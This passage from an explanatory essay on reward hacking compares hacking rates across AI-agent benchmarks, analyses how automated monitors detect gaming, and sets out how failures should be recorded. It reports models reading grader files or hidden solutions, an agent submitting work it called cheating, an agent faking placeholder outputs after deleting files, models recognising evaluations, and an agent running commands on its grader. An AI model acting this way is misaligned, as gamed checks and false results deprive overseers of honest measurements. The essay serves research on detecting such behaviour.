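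How often a model exploited one loophole was a poor predictor of how often it exploited another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sets but took the hidden solution in only 10%. For o3, the figures were 0% and 29.1%.

Roth and colleagues also varied the conditions for five of the models. Most hacked more as the games became harder, for example when they had fewer guesses in Wordle. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less when threatened. When three of the models played ten games in a row with memory carried over between games, they often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but almost always used it again after that.

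A newer benchmark, *BAITBENCH* (2026), planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found a much higher rate, with reward hacking in more than half of the runs. The rate was 82.5% in tasks where the same entities appeared in both the training and test data, but 16.3% in tasks whose data contained nothing to learn.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It is tempting to average these results into one rate for today's models, but they are percentages of different things.

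| Study | Share of what? | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Tasks in five benchmarks | Frontier models could exploit the task | 16% |
| Thaman | Tasks attempted, probably | Any logged exploit, including reading the grader's files | 0% to 13.9% |
| Roth and colleagues | Sets of three games | At least one use of a planted loophole | 17.2% on average |
| *BAITBENCH* | Runs | A judge decides that the submitted solution exploits the shortcut | Over 50% |

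The first row comes from *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which audited 1,968 tasks and found 323 that models could hack when given only the task description. This count measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often models exploit them in ordinary use.

The same act can count as hacking under one definition but not another. In *BAITBENCH*, agents often read the answers to the test set and used them to compare candidate solutions, but this did not count as hacking unless the final solution incorporated those answers. Roth and colleagues count a model as hacking as soon as it opens the hidden solution, and Thaman's software flags any read of the grader's files.

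The reported rate depends just as much on which examples are counted. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) calculates its rate only from examples where hacking is possible, which make up half the total in two of its tasks. A model that hacked 40 of 100 such examples would score 40%, but 20% if the 100 examples where hacking is impossible were also counted.

Even a total from a single organisation can mislead. Combining METR's two task sets gives 47 hacks in 1,215 runs, or 3.9%, which matches the rate in neither set. If the sets had been the same size, the combined rate would have been about 16%, with no change in o3's behaviour. Roth and colleagues weight their four loopholes equally, although one was available in 13 games and another in only 5. Weighting each loophole by the number of games that had it would lower the average from 17.2% to about 15%.

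The reported rate also depends on how hacking is detected. METR found that the best automated monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs when allowed to flag 5% of honest ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs involve hacking and a monitor catches 85 of them. It will also flag 495 of the 9,900 honest runs. The apparent rate is then 5.8% when the true rate is 1%, and only about one alarm in seven is real. The apparent rate is therefore not very informative until someone reads the flagged runs. *RH-Detect* reports that the four strongest monitors with results from all its sources were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of tool use than on other material, so the same monitor may need different corrections on different tests.

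Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and declined to compute a pooled effect because the studies measured incompatible things. They treat METR's cases as examples from particular tasks, not as estimates of how common hacking is. Comparisons within one test are much more reliable. For example, the gap between V3 and R1-Zero is informative because both did the same tasks under the same rules.

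### Do more capable models game more often?

Rogero's September 2026 review found no consistent answer to whether stronger models hack more. Cursor, a coding software company, found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, which sets tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, stronger models also generally hacked more, except for Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, stronger models hacked less.

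Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose that every model games 20% of the tasks it cannot solve honestly and 1% of the tasks it can. A weaker model that can solve half the tasks will game 10.5% of all tasks, and a stronger one that can solve 90% will game 2.9%. If harder tasks leave the stronger model able to solve only half, its rate will rise to 10.5% too. Thaman's results give some support to this explanation, since models with rates near zero on standard tasks gamed more on harder versions.

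The explanation is incomplete, because weak models may also fail to carry out an exploit. A fair comparison would record how many tasks each model could solve honestly, how many exploits it attempted, and how many of those succeeded.

### Which old lessons hold up

A suspiciously high score is still one of the best signs of gaming. Poolside's jump on a single benchmark resembles the sudden perfect scores in GenProg's repair experiment, and METR still looks for anomalous results. But noticing such a score still depends on having expected a lower one, and a company that hopes for a hundredfold speed-up may not be suspicious of a result that shows it.

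The measurements support patching more than the anecdotes did. Thaman made the tasks harder to exploit, for example by removing access to the grader's files. This cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, from about 6.5% to 0.8% (a relative fall of 87.7%), without reducing honest success. Patching worked less well for Poolside because its agents could find many other copies of the answers on the internet. Patching seems to work well when designers control everything the agent can reach.

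Systems do not always use the loopholes within their reach, although the old cases can suggest that they do. Roth's models ignored the planted loopholes in most sets of games. In an evolutionary search, an exploit found once by chance can spread through the population, whereas a trained model attempting a task once may never find the loophole. The difference narrows if developers train on successful attempts, because training then reinforces any exploit that worked.

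Unlike evolved robots, language models can also be asked not to cheat, but this has had limited effect. Roth's models hacked less when the instructions forbade it, but did not stop, and a prompt asking for valid work reduced hacking in *BAITBENCH* by only about 6 percentage points. Rogero reproduces METR's results from one experiment in 2025, in which models hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the designer probably intended. If each figure came from 20 runs, the last two would represent 14 and 19 runs, which is too small a sample to conclude that asking for intended methods increased hacking.

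### What a planted loophole cannot reveal

A planted loophole tests whether a model will use a flaw that the researchers already know about. Roth and colleagues' software detects four kinds of loophole, and they report how often a model wins without using any of them. If a model won through some other flaw in a game, the software would count the win as honest.

Planted flaws may also differ from those in real work. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* argues that researchers who use artificial tests with contradictory tasks risk studying the wrong question, because models exploit the tests on difficult, realistic problems anyway. Its example is GSO, a code optimisation benchmark, where models increasingly attacked the evaluation software when they were supposed to make programs faster. Models may also recognise artificial tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that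 models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, which makes it harder to know how they would behave elsewhere.

Researchers can look for unknown exploits by keeping a second set of tests that the agent never sees. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this method to thousands of attempts to optimise code, including graphics kernels like Sakana's. If the visible score rises while the hidden one stays level or falls, something is wrong, but a person has to inspect the code to tell whether the cause is an exploit or ordinary overfitting.

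Accidental discoveries reveal faults in the tools that people rely on, including faults that nobody thought to plant. After Poolside found the version history in SWE-Bench Pro, its staff checked related benchmarks and found the same leak in several of them. Somebody had already reported the leak in SWE-Bench Pro the year before.

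## How should a surprising failure be recorded?

Researchers should save the evidence of a surprising failure before they fix it, and describe what happened separately from their judgment of it. Several disagreements about the older cases have lasted because somebody fixed the code and kept only an account of the failure. Nobody can now tell whether Feldt's aircraft brakes exploited a number that rolled over to zero or one that had no meaningful value, but a copy of the simulator would probably settle it.

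### Save the run before fixing it

Fixing the bug changes the code that produced the behaviour, so researchers should first save an exact copy of that code, including the simulator and the scoring program.

The record should include the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The same code with the same seed normally repeats the same run. Without the seed, a colleague who reruns the code may see nothing odd. The network that had learned the Q\*bert exploit scored low in 22 of 30 games, so a single new game would have had a 73% chance of looking ordinary. A seed is less useful for a commercial language model because the developer may change or withdraw the model, and the log may then be the only lasting evidence.

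A log should cover more than what the agent typed. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) also collected records from the evaluation software, such as what the agent could reach and where the score came from. With these records, their method was 96% accurate at distinguishing agents that had used a loophole from agents that had merely had access to one, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts. In one task, two agents passed with the same reward, although one had solved the problem and the other had copied the answers from a public website. Researchers could not have told them apart from the finished work alone. Exploits also typically began partway through a run, after legitimate work, so researchers need the whole log.

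Video matters for anything that moves, because a strange gait is much easier to recognise on screen than in a table of joint angles.

Saved data also lets other people notice what the researchers missed. Lehman and colleagues describe how reviewers of a paper on digital organisms pointed out that some of the data fell into two groups. The researchers investigated and found that one group had genomes about twice as long as the other, because some organisms had accidentally copied their entire genome a second time.

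### A full record of the robot arm

David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen's 1996 robot arm is a worked example. In the table, "missing" marks information that Lehman and colleagues' account leaves out.

| Field | Entry for the robot arm | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | A newly modified simulator of the OSCAR-6 arm; exact version missing | Others can look for the same fault |
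| Seed, logs and video | Missing | Others can repeat or watch the run |
| Expected result | The arm turns directly to a target in midair, after about as much training as before | Explains why the result was surprising |
| Literal objective | Reach the target; exact formula missing | Readers can check what the score rewarded |
| Score | Missing, but evolution took five times as long as before | Separates success from a failed attempt |
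| Behaviour | The arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target, whipped it back so that the whole robot turned, and repeated this until it arrived | Remains useful if the explanation is wrong |
| How they noticed | Training was slow, so they watched the arm | Suggests which similar cases people would miss |
| Suspected cause | A bug introduced with the modification had disabled the main motor | Gives others something to test |
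| Fix | Missing | Others can apply it or improve on it |
| Result after the fix | Missing | Tests the suspected cause |
| Runs inspected | Missing | Supplies the denominator |
| Classification | Unclear | Readers can disagree with it without losing the facts |

The result after the fix would be especially useful. If training returned to its usual speed once the researchers turned the motor back on, the disabled motor explains the delay. If training stayed slow, the modification probably introduced another fault too.

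The project's own summary, *Robot Control*, does not mention a disabled motor. The page, from the Neural Networks Research Group, covers work at the University of Texas from 1994 to 1997 and reports that evolution found a "general, robust strategy" for reaching targets. It calls the arm Simderella, while Lehman and colleagues call it OSCAR-6. One name probably belongs to the simulator and the other to the arm.

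Without the code, it isn't even clear that the swing was physically possible. Let θ be the direction the base faces and q the angle of the elbow. If the arm starts at rest, only the elbow moves and the base turns without friction, then conservation of angular momentum gives

dθ = −f(q) dq,

where f(q) depends on how the arm's mass is distributed at that angle. Bending the elbow turns the base one way, and straightening it turns the base back by exactly the same amount, however fast each movement is. A slow turn followed by a quick return makes progress only if something else, such as friction, holds the base during the slow half. Lehman and colleagues attribute the turning to inertia and don't mention friction. If the simulator included realistic friction, or if other joints helped, the arm found a clever movement that a real robot could copy. If not, it may have overcome one bug by exploiting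 another.

### Watch the behaviour and attack the score

If the bug had not slowed training, Moriarty and Miikkulainen might never have watched the arm. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly, without waiting for a warning. Watching only the highest scorers would catch most successful exploits, but watching a few random runs as well would show how the system normally behaves.

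They also recommend an "adversarial mindset", which means looking for ways an agent could exploit design decisions that seem harmless. The best time to do this is before the experiment, when a researcher could spend half an hour listing ways to score well without doing the task, then save the list with the expected result. If an exploit appears later, the researcher can check the list to see whether anyone had foreseen it, which is hard to judge fairly from memory.

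This skill seems to improve with practice, but only up to a point. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, but still get comical results when they first try a new simulator.

### Keep observation and classification apart

The arm reached its targets, as its designers wanted, so it was probably not gaming its objective. But if they wanted a controller for an arm with a working motor, the swing was useless to them. The account doesn't describe their purpose in enough detail to tell whether this was specification gaming.

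Lehman and colleagues pair this story with one about a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had deliberately disabled. The search was meant to find ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. Because the gripper could not open or close, the researchers expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the arm hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open, so that the fingers held the box firmly. Both arms worked around a disabled part, but here the success defeated the researchers' reason for disabling it, a difference that the single label "gaming" would hide.

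Recent studies also classify the same behaviour differently:

- *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long engineering projects, counts an exploit attempt if the agent's commands show its purpose, even if something blocked the attempt or the agent later reversed it.
- *Incident-Arena* (2026) uses a suspicion score to separate broadly undesirable behaviour from exploits, and counts an exploit as successful only if the agent also received the reward.
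- *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts forbidden acts, such as editing a test, even when the agent's answer is correct. Merely reading the test files does not count.
- Thaman requires that the behaviour plausibly aim at the score, and makes exceptions for harmless exploration such as listing the contents of a folder.

A rule about acts has the advantage that researchers can set it before the experiment, whereas a rule about outcomes depends on who checks the answers. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* uses a rule about acts but also reports how many of the test-editing cases had correct answers, so readers who prefer a rule about outcomes can recalculate the result.

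*OWE-Bench* handles doubtful cases well. Language models read every trial, and people then checked each counted finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader. The total leaves out eleven borderline cases, including a kind in which an agent ran its measurements through an edited copy of a checking program. The released data lists these cases separately, with trial and step numbers, so readers who think some were exploits can look them up and change the total.

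### Give readers enough to count the case

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend five items for any report of reward hacking. An appendix to *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to leave some of them out. The team trained small language models to carry out tasks by typing commands, then made what they call a "light check" for reward hacking in their 9-billion-parameter model and found two clear cases.

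In the first, the agent was supposed to break a cipher by analysing its output, but read the key directly from the program. It called this cheating in its reasoning, then submitted the work anyway, saying the instructions did not forbid it. In the second, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both runs scored zero, so they did not inflate the model's published result. They would count as exploits under some of the rules above, but not as successful exploits under *Incident-Arena*'s.

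| Item | Reason to report it | In the *TMAX* appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A share of runs differs from a share of tasks | Individual runs |
| Access to the tests or scoring code | An agent may cheat only where it has the opportunity | Not described in general, though one agent could read the key |
| Number of independent runs | Turns cases into a rate | Missing |
| Rule for judging an exploit | Lets others count in the same way | Missing |
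| Persistence after the loophole is closed | Tests whether the fix worked | Missing |

Without the number of runs the researchers read, the failure rate is hard to estimate. Ivison and colleagues ran each benchmark task three times. A revised version of the benchmark has 89 tasks, so if the original has the same number, there were 267 runs. Two cases in 267 runs would be a rate of 0.7%, but if the researchers read only 40 runs, the rate would be 5%.

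The number of runs also matters when testing a fix. If an exploit appears in a share p of runs and the fix does nothing, the chance of seeing no exploit in n further runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A researcher who reruns the experiment once and sees normal behaviour learns very little about a rare exploit. If the exploit appears in 5% of runs, there is still a 36% chance that it won't appear in twenty runs, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. If it appears in 0.7% of runs, it takes about 400.

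The same paper documents a fix to its training tasks better. A language model classified 76.4% of the 14,601 draft tasks as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and only 7.7% as having no problems. Ivison and colleagues repaired 12,440 tasks and dropped 1,036. Training on the final set instead of the unrepaired one raised the trained model's score on an easier benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%. The repairs evidently helped, but the paper doesn't report running the classification again, so readers can't tell how many of the repaired tests are still too weak.

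Sometimes researchers can't fix the system. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines models that its researchers had not trained and so could not patch. The researchers instead judged the answers again and reported the correction, including the direction in which it changed the results. This is a reasonable substitute for a fix, because readers can at least see how misleading the original score was.

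### Where to publish the record

No single outlet preserves everything a reader might need.

| Outlet | Example | What it preserves | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix to a paper | *TMAX* | Task names, the model and quotations from its reasoning | Readers interested in gaming, because the paper is about something else |
| Shared list | Krakovna's spreadsheet | Many cases in a common format, with links | Logs, caveats and the number of runs |
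| Software issue | The arm that moved the table | The exact software version and any replies from its maintainers | The purpose of the original experiment |
| AI Incident Database | The CoastRunners boat | A numbered entry and a copy of the report | Experimental details, because the form is designed for harms |
| System card | OpenAI's report on o3 | The model version and the developer's test procedure | Individual runs and independent judgment |

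The boat's entry in the AI Incident Database puts a research failure into a form designed for accidents. *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games* (Incident 65) lists OpenAI as both the developer of the system and the party it harmed. The incident date is 22 December 2016, but another field gives an estimated date of the 21st. OpenAI published its post on the 21st, so both dates probably refer to the announcement and not to the experiment. The database's software suggests gender bias in Google Translate and an attack on Tesla's lane recognition as similar incidents, but neither involves a gamed score.

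The entry is still useful because it correctly labels the problem as one of specification, and because the database stores the text of OpenAI's post in case the original disappears. The database is better suited to failures that harm someone outside the experiment, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Ulurmak and Kurban consider it authoritative about the tests the developer says it used, but not independent evidence that one model is safer than another. An overall figure can also hide the important cases, as the 1% average for o3 did.

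It is probably best to put the full record in an appendix or data file and use the other outlets to help people find it. If the fault is in shared software, filing an issue lets the maintainers fix it for everyone. A shared list can then give a short description and link to the issue, as *Specification Gaming Examples* does for the arm that moved the table.

### What recording costs

The most obvious drawback is the time it takes to read the runs. At ten minutes each, 267 runs take about 45 hours, which may be why Ivison and colleagues settled for a light check. If a language model reads them first and flags 5%, people have 13 to read, which takes about two hours. They should also read some unflagged runs, because the model will miss cases. Writing the record need not take long, since a few lines are enough for most odd results. Any that change a study's conclusion or reveal a fault in shared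 software need a full record.

Embarrassment is harder to reduce, particularly when reporting a failure honestly also loses points. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* notes that in August 2026 Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, began giving zero to attempts on one coding benchmark if it found that they involved reward hacking. That is fair if the same organisation checks every model. If developers had to report their own cases, those who looked hardest would lose the most points, and the easiest way to keep a high rank would be to look less carefully. Ivison and colleagues had less to lose by reporting their two cases, since both had already scored zero.

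Confidentiality can justify delaying the public record of a failure. *Incident-Arena* mentions that in an earlier version of one task, an agent ran its own commands on the machine that graded it. Publishing the exact steps for such an attack could endanger anyone who uses the same software. Researchers should first report the flaw privately to the maintainers, then publish a record once it has been fixed.

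A published exploit may also enter the training data of later models, which could then repeat it or recognise the test. Ulurmak and Kurban list several levels of exposure, from exact copies of test questions to repeated public discussion of a benchmark. An agent with web access can also look for the answers during the test, as Poolside's agents did. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* raises the same concern about releasing its own questions.

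If researchers keep everything private, outsiders can't check the result. As a compromise, they can publish the type of exploit, the judging rule and the counts, but withhold the answers and any working attack code. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. Once the test is out of use, they can release the files so readers can confirm that they match the hash. Moriarty and Miikkulainen's simulator is so old that secrecy would protect nothing, and releasing its code might explain how the arm turned.
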